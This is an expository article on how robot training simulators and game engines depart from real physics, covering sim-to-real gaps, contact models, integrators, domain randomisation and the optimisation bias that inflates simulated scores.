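# Stylised training environments and the sim-to-real gap

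## What is a stylised training environment, and what is a sim-to-real gap?

Engineers often use simulators to train AI systems that act, such as robots, driving software and language-model agents. A simulator is a program that models an environment, accepts an action, and computes what happens next. No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, a system can learn behaviour that works in the simulator but fails outside it. The risk is greatest where the simulator follows conventions that its builders chose for speed or convenience, or that a game studio chose to make the controls feel good to players.

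### One robot in one room

LoCoBot is a small wheeled robot, about 60 cm tall and 35 cm across, with a camera that records colour and depth. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), it starts in an unfamiliar room and has to reach a spot specified by distance and direction. At each step it can turn left or right by 30 degrees, drive forward 25 cm, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal, and fails if 200 steps go by first.

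A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to one of those four actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and an estimate of the robot's position. Engineers train such a network in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions without being shown a correct route, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In imitation learning, somebody records demonstrations, for instance by steering LoCoBot with a joystick, and the network learns to reproduce what the demonstrator did in each situation.

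Kadian and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments show how much time simulators save. They trained each policy for 500 million steps. At an optimistic one second per step, a single real robot would need nearly sixteen years. Testing on a real robot was also slow. The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, with a person watching throughout, while the simulated counterpart took under a minute. Simulators have since become faster, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes ones that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

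Training in simulation is also safer, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and could damage a real robot. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives safety and the scarcity of real data as reasons why reinforcement learning stays mostly in simulators. Imitation learning needs simulators less, since demonstrations can come from the real robot, but simulated data can supplement a small set of them. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) reports a method that combines real demonstrations with simulated data and raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

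To run faster, robot simulators commonly simplify contact between bodies and advance time in coarse steps. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the resulting motion can look plausible while being inconsistent with what a real robot would do. Simulated motion can also be unrealistic because it was designed for human players. In many game engines, a body that runs into a wall slides along it, which makes for smooth human control, as Kadian and colleagues point out.

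A stylised environment is a training environment that follows conventions chosen for speed, playability or convenience instead of measured reality. A quirk is a specific regularity of this sort that is true in the simulator but false outside it. The sliding wall is a quirk, and a sensible one unless someone uses the simulator to train a robot.

### Wrong numbers and wrong rules

Suppose the simulator sets the friction coefficient $\mu$ between LoCoBot's wheels and the floor to 0.8, but the real value is 0.5. This coefficient limits how hard the robot can brake. With the wheels locked, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From one metre per second, the simulated robot stops in 6.4 cm and the real one in 10.2 cm, so a policy that has learned to start braking 8 cm from a wall will hit it.

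This is a parametric error because the equation is fine but one number in it is wrong. Somebody can remove the disagreement by dragging the robot across the floor with a spring scale, working out the correct value, 0.5, and entering it.

When LoCoBot tries to drive 25 cm forward into a wall at an angle of 30 degrees, a simulator with a simple sliding rule discards the part of the motion that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it, so the simulated robot moves about 22 cm. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that force it to stop on contact, so it stays where it is. Changing the simulated friction, mass or motor strength can't reproduce this, because the sliding rule doesn't use those quantities. This is a structural error, meaning that the simulator lacks a real effect or follows a wrong rule, and only a different rule can fix it.

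Habitat, the simulator that Kadian and colleagues used, has a setting that turns sliding off. This setting swaps one rule for another, so even if we call it a parameter, there is no real-world quantity to measure and set it to. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that sliding was still on by default, and that one of the public codebases it examined had it on for both training and testing.

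The distinction matters because the two errors need different fixes. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives an example of each. If commands reach the motors late, an engineer can calibrate the delay, but if an object deforms and the simulator doesn't model deformation, the engineer needs a better model. Estimating a simulator's parameters from real measurements is called system identification. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may be ineffective when the model's basic assumptions are false, such as when a simulator treats a soft body as rigid.

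The line is blurrier in practice than these examples suggest. A rubber wheel flattens a little under load, so the robot travels slightly less per turn than the wheel's measured radius implies. A simulator with perfectly rigid wheels lacks this effect, which is a structural error by definition, yet reducing the simulated radius by a millimetre gets the distance right. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) argues that roboticists should look for such substitutes deliberately, while accepting that the best value may differ from the measured one and may change with the resolution of the simulation. A substitute reproduces only the behaviour it was fitted to, so the smaller radius corrects the distance but doesn't capture how the wheel grips in a turn. A simulator with a structural error therefore can't be correct in every respect, but it can still be correct enough for a given job.

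### Two gaps, and why one can be small when the other is large

People use "sim-to-real gap" loosely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses it for any discrepancy between something simulated and its real counterpart, whether a sensor reading or the behaviour of a whole car. Aljalbout and colleagues draw a useful distinction between the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's scores in the two.

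Their notation starts from a transition rule $T(\cdot \mid s, a)$, which gives the probabilities of the next state when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. For LoCoBot, $s$ would include its position, its heading and the layout of the room. There are two such rules, $T_{\text{sim}}$ for the simulator and $T_{\text{real}}$ for the world, and the gap in dynamics is the expected divergence between them:

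$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_{\text{real}}}\Big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two predictions are. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ means that the average runs over states and actions as they occur in the real environment, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{real}}$. A second formula of the same form covers perception, replacing the next state with the sensor readings that a state produces. For Aljalbout and colleagues, the reality gap also includes differences in actuation (what the motors do with a command) and in system design (such as communication delays and safety stops), but they give no formulas for these.

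For the performance gap one needs a score. The return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is the reward it can expect to collect over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The performance gap is the absolute difference between the two returns:

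$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

Only the second gap depends on the policy. Suppose the goal is 5 m straight ahead, stopping there earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The simulated robot moves exactly 25 cm per forward step, while the real one, on a thick carpet, moves 22 cm. If $D$ is the distance between predicted and actual position, the simulator is wrong by 3 cm on every forward step, whatever the policy.

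One policy has learned to drive forward twenty times and stop. In simulation it stops at the goal, and its return is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. On the carpet it stops after 4.4 m, 60 cm short of the goal, and its return is 0, so its performance gap is about 0.82.

Another policy checks its position after every step and stops when it has reached the goal. It behaves identically in simulation. On the carpet it takes 23 steps, stops 6 cm past the goal, and earns $0.99^{23}$, about 0.79. Its performance gap is under 0.03, even though the room and the faulty simulator are the same.

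A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still work in the real world if it uses feedback or avoids the situations the simulator gets wrong. A policy that keeps to the middle of every corridor never touches the walls, so the sliding rule doesn't affect it. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary.

Conversely, a small $G_{\text{dyn}}$ does not prevent a policy from relying on the simulator's errors. $G_{\text{dyn}}$ averages over what happens in the real environment, so an error at walls adds little to it if real robots seldom touch them. A policy trained in the simulator may still touch walls constantly, and Kadian and colleagues found policies that had learned to use the sliding rule as a shortcut.

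The performance gap also has limitations as a measure. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising it, but a robot that never moves scores zero in both simulation and reality, and so meets that objective perfectly. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether a policy did better in simulation or in reality. One of the nine policies that Kadian and colleagues tested did considerably better in reality, scoring 0.53 in their lab and 0.37 in a simulated copy of it, on a scale that combines success with directness of route.

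The formula also depends on the reward measuring the same thing in simulation and in reality, which it may not. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* describes a simulated assembly task that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. In that case the simulated score is wrong even if the simulated physics is accurate.

### Evolved robots and minimal simulations

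Roboticists met the problem in the 1990s, in a field called evolutionary robotics, where they evolved robot controllers instead of writing them. A program generated a population of small neural networks, tested each one on a task, discarded the poor performers, and replaced them with mutated combinations of the good ones, over hundreds of generations. Testing on real robots was slow, batteries ran down, and machines broke. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites a run on a real robot that took 65 hours to produce a controller that could only drive around without bumping into things.

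Simulation was the obvious solution, but it had a poor reputation. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that it was almost certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". *Noise and The Reality Gap*, a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, listed several early results that supported his warning. In one, controllers evolved in a crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one. Another group evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. These also transferred badly until the group ran evolution for a few more generations on the real robot.

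Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a more careful Khepera simulator, with constants fitted to measurements, and varied only the random noise on sensors and motors. They evolved controllers with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. Then they loaded the controllers onto the robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Controllers evolved with realistic noise matched best, averaging 8 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking a light. The averages were 6.2 and 5.6 with no noise, and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise. These figures are rough, because the researchers gave the marks themselves and each average covers five controllers.

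The individual failures are more convincing. One controller from the noise-free simulator circled its arena in simulation by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and hit things on the side where the controller was blind. A controller from the double-noise simulator depended on the noise, which occasionally pushed two sensor readings over a threshold at the same time and drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it mostly jittered on the spot.

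*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, calls this work arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics, although Jakobi himself credits Beer and Gallagher with a success in 1992. His more lasting contribution came two years later, in answer to critics who had argued that a simulator good enough for complicated robots would be so slow and hard to build that it would lose its advantage over hardware. Jakobi replied that a simulator only has to be roughly right about the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, which he called the base set. Everything else is there only because a simulation has to contain something, and it should be varied at random so that the controller cannot rely on it.

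The changes have to come between trials, because controllers can evolve to rely on noise that is always present, as the jittering robot showed. If a feature varies from one trial to the next, a controller that relies on it will score well only some of the time, and evolution will favour one that ignores it. Jakobi also varied the base set, by smaller amounts, so that controllers had to tolerate inaccuracies in how he had modelled the features that did matter.

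Jakobi's demonstration used a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and must turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator used two separate straight corridors in place of the junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. The wall behind the robot was now solid, whereas the real maze has an opening there, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Corridor widths varied between 13 and 23 cm.

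The simulation took about 300 lines of code. Evolution needed around 1,000 generations, which took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months of continuous driving on a real robot. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller on the real Khepera sixty times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it did the task satisfactorily every time. The 11 cm corridor was outside the range of widths it had evolved in.

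Jakobi judged success only by whether the real robot reliably did its job, without comparing its performance to the simulated score. By this test, a motionless robot correctly counts as a failure. Later researchers adopted the randomising half of his idea and called it domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the practice to him.

He acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach. Someone has to work out in advance what the behaviour depends on, and the accidental features of a simulator can be hard to spot. No reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation, and if the base set is too small, the task becomes impossible in the simulator even when it is easy in reality.

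## Which physical shortcuts do simulators and game engines take?

Jakobi's method depends on knowing which features of a simulator are accidental. In current simulators, many accidental features come from the physics engine, the component that computes how bodies move and collide. An engine advances time in small jumps called ticks or time steps, often of 1 to 10 milliseconds. At each tick, it detects which bodies are touching, works out the forces between them, and moves everything forward (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023, *Contact Models in Robotics*). All three stages involve shortcuts, mostly to save computing time.

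### Finding the contacts

Physics engines usually test for collisions with a simpler shape than the detailed mesh that may appear on screen. GJK, the standard algorithm for measuring the distance between two shapes, only works on convex ones, which have no hollows. If a simulated robot hand is reaching for a mug, the quickest fix is to replace the mug with its convex hull, the shape cling film would take if stretched tightly around it. The hull closes both the opening and the handle, so a finger that should pass through the handle stops at an invisible surface. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, describes this as material that exists only in the collision model. Engineers can instead cut the mug into several convex pieces beforehand, or build it from boxes, spheres and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). Both methods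 get closer to the real shape, but give the engine more pairs of shapes to check.

The engine also checks for collisions only at each tick. With a 10 ms step, a ball flying at 5 m/s moves 5 cm between checks, so it can pass through a 2 cm board without overlapping it at any check. Many engines offer a slower check that covers the path between ticks.

Most engines then reduce each contact to one or more points. A real fingertip flattens against the mug and touches it over a small patch, which resists twisting. A single point has no area, so ordinary friction there can't resist a twist about the axis through it. An object pinched between two such fingertips swings freely around the line that joins them, unless the engine adds a separate friction coefficient for twisting.

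### Working out the forces

For rigid bodies, the ideal rules are short. Let $\lambda_N$ be the force pressing two touching surfaces apart, and $c_N$ the speed at which they separate. The Signorini condition requires

$$\lambda_N \ge 0, \qquad c_N \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_N\, c_N = 0.$$

Surfaces can push but not pull, they can't move into each other, and the contact force vanishes as soon as they separate. Under Coulomb's law, friction can't exceed $\mu$ times the normal force $N$, whatever its direction. Under the maximum dissipation principle, sliding friction points directly against the motion. Together these rules form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is hard to solve because it isn't convex, so a solver can't just follow the slope downhill to a single best answer. Most engines therefore relax at least one of the rules.

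A common choice is to limit friction separately along two axes. Take a crate that presses on the floor with 100 N, with $\mu = 0.5$. Real friction can resist a push of up to 50 N in any direction. An engine with separate limits allows 50 N along $x$ and another 50 N along $y$, so against a diagonal push it can supply

$$\sqrt{50^2 + 50^2} \approx 71 \text{ N},$$

which is 41% too much. A push of 60 N would move the real crate in any direction, but the simulated crate moves along the axes and sticks on the diagonal. If we plot the forces that friction allows, the true limit is a round cone and the engine's version is a four-sided pyramid around it. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding in a straight line, and the pyramid made it drift sideways, because the maximum dissipation principle then pulls the friction force towards the corners.

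No value of $\mu$ corrects the excess friction on the diagonal, because lowering it enough to do so makes friction too weak along the axes. The error comes from the pyramid's shape, and adding more sides reduces it. Other engines have the opposite error. The pyramid in Genesis, a recent open-source simulator, lies inside the cone, so friction is correct along the axes but 29% too weak on the diagonal, according to its *Rigid Constraint Model* documentation.

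Another shortcut is to make contacts soft, so that bodies overlap slightly and the force grows with the overlap. With a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre, an object pressing with 10 N sinks in by 1 mm. Engines often don't base the softness on the material, even though steel and rubber give by different amounts. MuJoCo, an engine designed for robotics, derives it from how easily a force at the contact would accelerate the bodies, which Le Lidec and colleagues call a numerical trick with no physical purpose. The trick makes the problem easier to solve and guarantees a single answer. Abuelsamen notes that, as a result, a resting object sinks to the same depth whatever its mass.

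MuJoCo also softens friction along the surface, so a contact under steady load creeps slightly where a real one would stick. It also replaces the hard problem with a convex one, which makes sliding surfaces repel each other before they touch. This gap is the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient $\mu$ and the sliding speed. At 1 m/s with $\mu = 0.5$, it is 0.5 mm for a 1 ms step and 5 mm for a 10 ms step. Le Lidec and colleagues say it is still debated whether this matters for robots.

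Even with the contact rules settled, an engine may not finish calculating the forces. A popular method, projected Gauss-Seidel, adjusts the force at one contact at a time and cycles through all the contacts repeatedly. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that the version in Bullet, an engine from computer graphics, may return an intermediate result when it reaches a fixed number of cycles. Stopping early causes the most error when contacts strongly affect each other. When Le Lidec and colleagues put a simulated 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the methods that work contact by contact never converged.

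The rules can also leave the forces undetermined. A rigid four-legged table can stand still with its weight divided among its legs in many ways, and Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, discuss how the solver arrives at one of them. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the contact-by-contact methods often produced forces that stretched a resting cube from within. The cube's motion was still correct, but a policy that uses force sensors in a robot's fingertips would learn from readings that a real sensor might not give.

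### Moving everything forward

Once the engine has the forces, it updates velocities and positions as if nothing changed during the tick. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and angular frequency $\omega = 10$ per second. Its energy per unit mass, $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$, should stay constant forever. The simplest update, explicit Euler, uses only values from the start of a step of length $h$:

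$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

Substituting these into the energy gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n.$$

With $h = 0.01$ s, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or one second, the spring has 2.7 times its initial energy, and the energy keeps growing.

Implicit Euler uses the values from the end of the step on the right-hand side. It divides the energy by 1.01 at each step, so only 37% is left after a second. It can't become unstable, but a simulated springy leg loses energy that a real one would keep.

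Semi-implicit Euler computes the new velocity from the old position, then the new position from the new velocity. For this spring, it keeps $v^2 + \omega^2x^2 - h\omega^2xv$ exactly constant. The last term is small, so the true energy oscillates by about 5% either way without a long-term trend. The method takes no more computation than explicit Euler, and Le Lidec and colleagues use it throughout their comparison.

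Semi-implicit Euler integration is stable only while $h\omega$ stays below 2, where $h$ is the time step and $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the contact's vibration. This is why soft contacts and long time steps tend to go together. A 100 g object resting on a contact spring with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre vibrates at about 3,200 radians per second, so the time step has to stay under 0.63 ms. An engine that needs longer steps must either soften the contact or use an integration method that drains energy.

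### How four engines compare

Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, ran the same models in several engines. In their hardest test, a simulated arm and hand, modelled on the Shadow Hand, gripped a capsule while the arm swung around. They chose this test because grasping had proved difficult in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge. That competition's simulation was built on the open-source engine ODE and was borderline usable for at least six of the programme's nine months. For each engine, they looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

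| Engine | Contact model | Usual solver | Longest step that kept the grasp (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | Rigid, friction pyramid | One contact at a time | 1/32 ms |
| ODE | Rigid, friction pyramid | One contact at a time | 1/4 ms |
| PhysX | Rigid, friction pyramid | One contact at a time | 2 ms |
| MuJoCo | Soft, convex approximation | All contacts together | 16 ms |

The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of about 500. Every engine in the table held the capsule when the step was short enough, so their models predicted the same outcome. Erez and colleagues write that with longer steps, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model".

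Erez and colleagues disclosed that they had developed MuJoCo, and they left open whether better tuning would have helped the other engines. They limited the test to spheres and capsules because collisions between more complex shapes would have needed a separate comparison. The results did not all favour MuJoCo, and in a scene typical of games, with 27 loose capsules falling on a floor, it was the slowest engine and ODE was the fastest.

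One study measured each engine's accuracy by comparing its results at longer time steps with its own result at a tiny one. MuJoCo did best by orders of magnitude, but an engine with a wrong rule can pass this test because it is compared only with itself. Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the main solvers in one framework, so that nothing else differed, and checked the contact models against physical laws. They could calculate exactly how much energy a sliding cube should lose, and only solving the full nonlinear problem gave a close match. The convex approximation, the type of model MuJoCo uses, made the cube bounce. It was also the most sensitive to the time step, because the cube slid at a height proportional to the step.

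These findings are compatible, because MuJoCo's model is robust for a grasp, where many contacts stick at once and other solvers fail, but less faithful when things slide. How much the choice of contact model matters depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot, Solo-12, walking on flat ground with $\mu = 0.9$, and the choice hardly affected its speed. On bumpy ground with $\mu = 0.3$, the feet slipped and the speeds under different models soon diverged. These tests were entirely in simulation, so they show how far the models differ from one another and from the ideal laws, but not how a real robot would have moved.

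### What the engines of 2025 and 2026 change

Much of the recent progress is in speed. MuJoCo Warp runs MuJoCo on graphics processors. *mjlab* (2026) describes a training framework built on MuJoCo Warp, in which a single data object holds many independent copies of a scene, so thousands advance together. MuJoCo Warp keeps MuJoCo's soft contacts but, according to Abuelsamen, lacks its "noslip" pass, an optional step that reduces slow sliding at contacts that should stick.

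Newton, a framework that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research developed and gave to the Linux Foundation (2025), goes further by letting users choose among several solvers. MuJoCo Warp is one of the main ones. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, which announced version 1.0 in 2026, describes improvements at the first two stages of the tick.

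For collision detection, Newton can use a signed distance field, a grid that stores each point's distance from the nearest surface, with negative values inside the object. Engineers can build it from the original design file, so a mug keeps its opening and handle. The grid in NVIDIA's example has up to 128 cells along its longest side. At that resolution, each cell on a 10 cm part is about 0.8 mm wide, and details much smaller than that are lost.

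Newton offers hydroelastic contact, an idea from the Drake simulator, which computes pressure over a patch and so lets a simulated fingertip resist twisting. It also has solvers for cables, cloth, rubber and loose ground. These features remove some structural errors, but somebody still has to choose the stiffness of the patch, and the sample settings for a cube-lifting task still advance in steps of about 4 ms. NVIDIA reports speed-ups of 252 times for locomotion and 475 times for manipulation over MJX, an earlier version of MuJoCo for GPUs, but these are a vendor's figures for its own hardware.

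The choice of solvers makes published results harder to interpret. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely used training framework that has run on PhysX and is adding Newton. An experiment "in Isaac Lab" may therefore use either PhysX's contact model or MuJoCo's, which err in different ways. Even "Newton with MuJoCo Warp" leaves the source of the contacts unclear, because Newton can replace MuJoCo's contacts with its own, as Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains. Abuelsamen recommends that papers state the solver as well as the simulator. None of the surveyed papers reports how deep a loaded fingertip sinks into the object it is gripping, although NVIDIA's benchmark code already computes this kind of depth for assembly tasks.

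### What games add

Roboticists also train robots in simulators built on game engines. CARLA, for driving, and AirSim, for drones and cars, use Unreal Engine. Game studios need controls that respond instantly and scenes that never visibly break, so they deliberately use some conventions that depart from physics.

The player's character is usually a capsule that a program called a character controller moves directly, without simulated legs or motors. At each tick, the controller checks what the capsule would hit if it moved as the player asked, and adjusts the movement. It lifts the capsule over low steps, stops it from slipping down gentle slopes, and slides it along walls, as in LoCoBot's simulator. Many controllers also let the player steer the character in mid-air.

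If a character running at 6 m/s reverses direction in a tenth of a second, it accelerates at 120 m/s², about twelve times gravity. This is possible because the character's motion doesn't depend on its feet pushing against the ground. A real runner on flat ground depends on friction, which with $\mu = 1$ can supply only one times gravity, so the same reversal would take at least 1.2 seconds.

Game engines also add artificial damping, which removes some of a body's speed even when nothing else is slowing it down. If an engine removes 1% of the speed at each tick and runs at 60 ticks per second, an object drifting through empty space loses 45% of its speed in one second. At 120 ticks per second with the same setting, it loses 70%. Erez and colleagues found that one of Bullet's joint settings worked roughly this way, by specifying the fraction of velocity to keep at the next step.

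They also gave the more drastic example of PhysX and a rival game engine, Havok, which in 2015 ignored Coriolis forces, including the effect that makes a spinning object wobble when its mass is unevenly distributed. If you throw a phone so that it spins end over end, it usually also twists in the air. Without this effect, it keeps spinning steadily around the same axis.

To save computation, many engines put an object to sleep when its speed stays below a threshold for a short time, meaning they stop updating it until something touches it. This is harmless for a box on a level floor. But if a robot leaves a cup almost balanced on its edge, the cup may start to tip so slowly that the engine freezes it in place, and the robot gets the reward for placing it even though the cup would have fallen.

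Games also script some outcomes instead of simulating them. An object may jump into the character's hand when the player presses a button within range, or a door may open when the character crosses an invisible line. Grip, weight and hinge friction then have no effect, so a system trained in the game gains nothing by learning about them.

Users can switch off some of these shortcuts. When Legged Robotics, the group behind the RaiSim simulator, benchmarked Bullet, it set damping to zero and disabled sleeping. But the same shortcuts can save time in robotics. Humanoid Guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation* reports that Newton now offers optional sleeping for MuJoCo Warp, and that sleeping objects wake on contact.

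### What is usually left out

So far these are errors in things that the engine does compute. Aljalbout and colleagues also catalogue effects that most simulators omit or reduce to something much simpler, together with what happens on a real robot as a result. The main ones are:

| Omitted effect | What happens in reality | Symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motor lag | Torque takes time to build up after a command | Fast movements are late, jerky or unstable |
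| Backlash | Gears have play, so the motor turns a little before the joint does | The joint jitters near its target, and fine movements fail |
| Battery sag | Voltage drops under load, and more so with age | Jumps and hard accelerations fall short |
| Flexing parts | Links and frames bend and vibrate | The hand misses the point that the joint angles imply |
| Wear and heat | Joints loosen, and motors and sensors change as they warm up | A policy that used to work drifts or starts to vibrate |
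| Delays | Commands and readings arrive late or not at all | The robot freezes, slows down or makes a jerky emergency stop |
| Correlated sensor noise | One reading's error resembles the last one's | The robot acts on a steady error, such as a shelf that appears too close |

Small amounts of voltage sag, bending or delay are enough to cause trouble. A motor's maximum torque scales with voltage, so it drops by 12% if the battery sags from 25 to 22 volts when the robot is working hardest. If a 70 cm arm bends by half a degree at the shoulder, its hand is off by 6 mm. With a delay of 50 ms, a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts to a position 5 cm behind its current one.

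Several of these effects combine in the motors. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Liu lists delay, torque limits, temperature, backlash and the motor's own control software as reasons why the torque a joint delivers differs from the torque the policy commanded. Some researchers therefore train a separate network to predict the delivered torque.

Most simulators include sensor noise, but they typically add a fresh random error to each reading, and these errors largely cancel out when readings are averaged. If each distance reading is off by 1 cm at random, the average of 100 readings is off by only about 1 mm. But if a real depth camera reads 1 cm short on a shiny surface every time, the average is still 1 cm short. A policy that learned in simulation to rely on averaged readings will repeatedly reach to the wrong place.

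There is little evidence on which omissions matter most, because researchers seldom isolate them. Abuelsamen reports that the team behind MuJoCo Playground, a training framework, attributed failures of a low-cost robot hand to flexing parts without measuring the flex. The DeXtreme team, which trained a robot hand to turn a cube, listed four possible reasons why the real hand did worse than the simulated one, including a faulty thumb, but tested none of them separately. Abuelsamen finds that when researchers have traced a cause, it has usually been in perception or the motors, not in contact. When the DeXtreme team replayed recorded real movements in the simulator, the hand and the cube overlapped because the tracking system had recorded the cube in the wrong position, though others have often cited the overlap as a failure of the contact model.

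## How does training turn a simulator's shortcut into a failure outside it?

A simulator's shortcuts cause problems only when someone trains or tests a policy in it. Training keeps the behaviours that score highest in simulation. Some of these would also work elsewhere, but others score well only because of errors in the simulator. The training algorithm uses only the score, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

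### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Suppose engineers have 1,000 policies that are all equally good, each with a real score of 0.6. The simulator misjudges each policy by a random amount, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the engineers picked a policy at random, its simulated score would be right on average. But they pick the policy with the highest score, and the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The winner therefore appears to score

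$$0.6 + 3.24 \times 0.05 \approx 0.76,$$

and still scores 0.6 on a real robot. With 10 policies the winner would appear to score 0.68, and with a million, 0.84. Searching for longer makes the estimate worse, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. The proof is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true score and $\hat J(\pi)$ its simulated score, which is right on average. The highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of any particular policy, including the one that is truly best. Averaging over the simulator's possible errors gives

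$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\Big] \ge \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

In their version, the errors come from drawing physical parameters such as mass and friction at random. The bias shrinks as training averages over more draws, but this relies on the real robot's parameters coming from the same distribution. A rule that is wrong in every copy of the simulator, like the sliding wall, doesn't average out.

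Reinforcement learning also adjusts one network in small steps rather than picking from a fixed list. If brushing against a wall gains the simulated robot a few centimetres, later versions of the policy will brush against walls more often. Training can therefore move steadily towards exploiting a simulator's error, whereas the engineers in the example found one by luck. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* cites a similar 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces poorly.

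### Splitting the loss into three

An inflated score is misleading, but it isn't the same as a bad policy. In the example, the engineers lose nothing by choosing the winner, because every policy is equally good. To see what training in simulation actually costs, let $\pi^*$ be the policy that would do best in reality and $\hat\pi$ the one that training produces. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, split the loss by adding and subtracting both policies' simulated scores:

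$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)}_{\text{undervaluation}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate}}$$

The undervaluation is how much lower the best real policy scores in the simulator than in reality. Nobody chose that policy for its simulated score, so selection doesn't inflate this term. The preference is zero or negative as long as training found the highest simulated score. Selection does inflate the overestimate, because training chose $\hat\pi$ for its high simulated score.

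Now let the 1,000 policies differ in real quality, with real scores that vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the simulator's errors. The best of them really scores about 0.76. The policy with the highest simulated score appears to score 0.83, but on average half of its lead over the other policies comes from simulator error, so it really scores 0.71. The undervaluation is zero on average, and the loss is

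$$0.76 - 0.71 = 0 + (0.76 - 0.83) + (0.83 - 0.71) = 0.05.$$

Using the simulator was still worthwhile, since a policy picked at random would score 0.6. If the simulator's errors were twice as large as the real differences, only a fifth of the winning policy's lead would be real, and that policy would score 0.67.

### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong a simulator can be about a whole attempt if it is nearly right at every step.

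Suppose the simulator and the real environment give the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and attempts go on forever with discount factor $\gamma$. The highest possible return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $e$ be the total-variation error, the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of any outcome of a single step. If the simulated robot has a 3% chance of slipping and the real one has a 4% chance, and the environments are otherwise identical, $e$ is 0.01.

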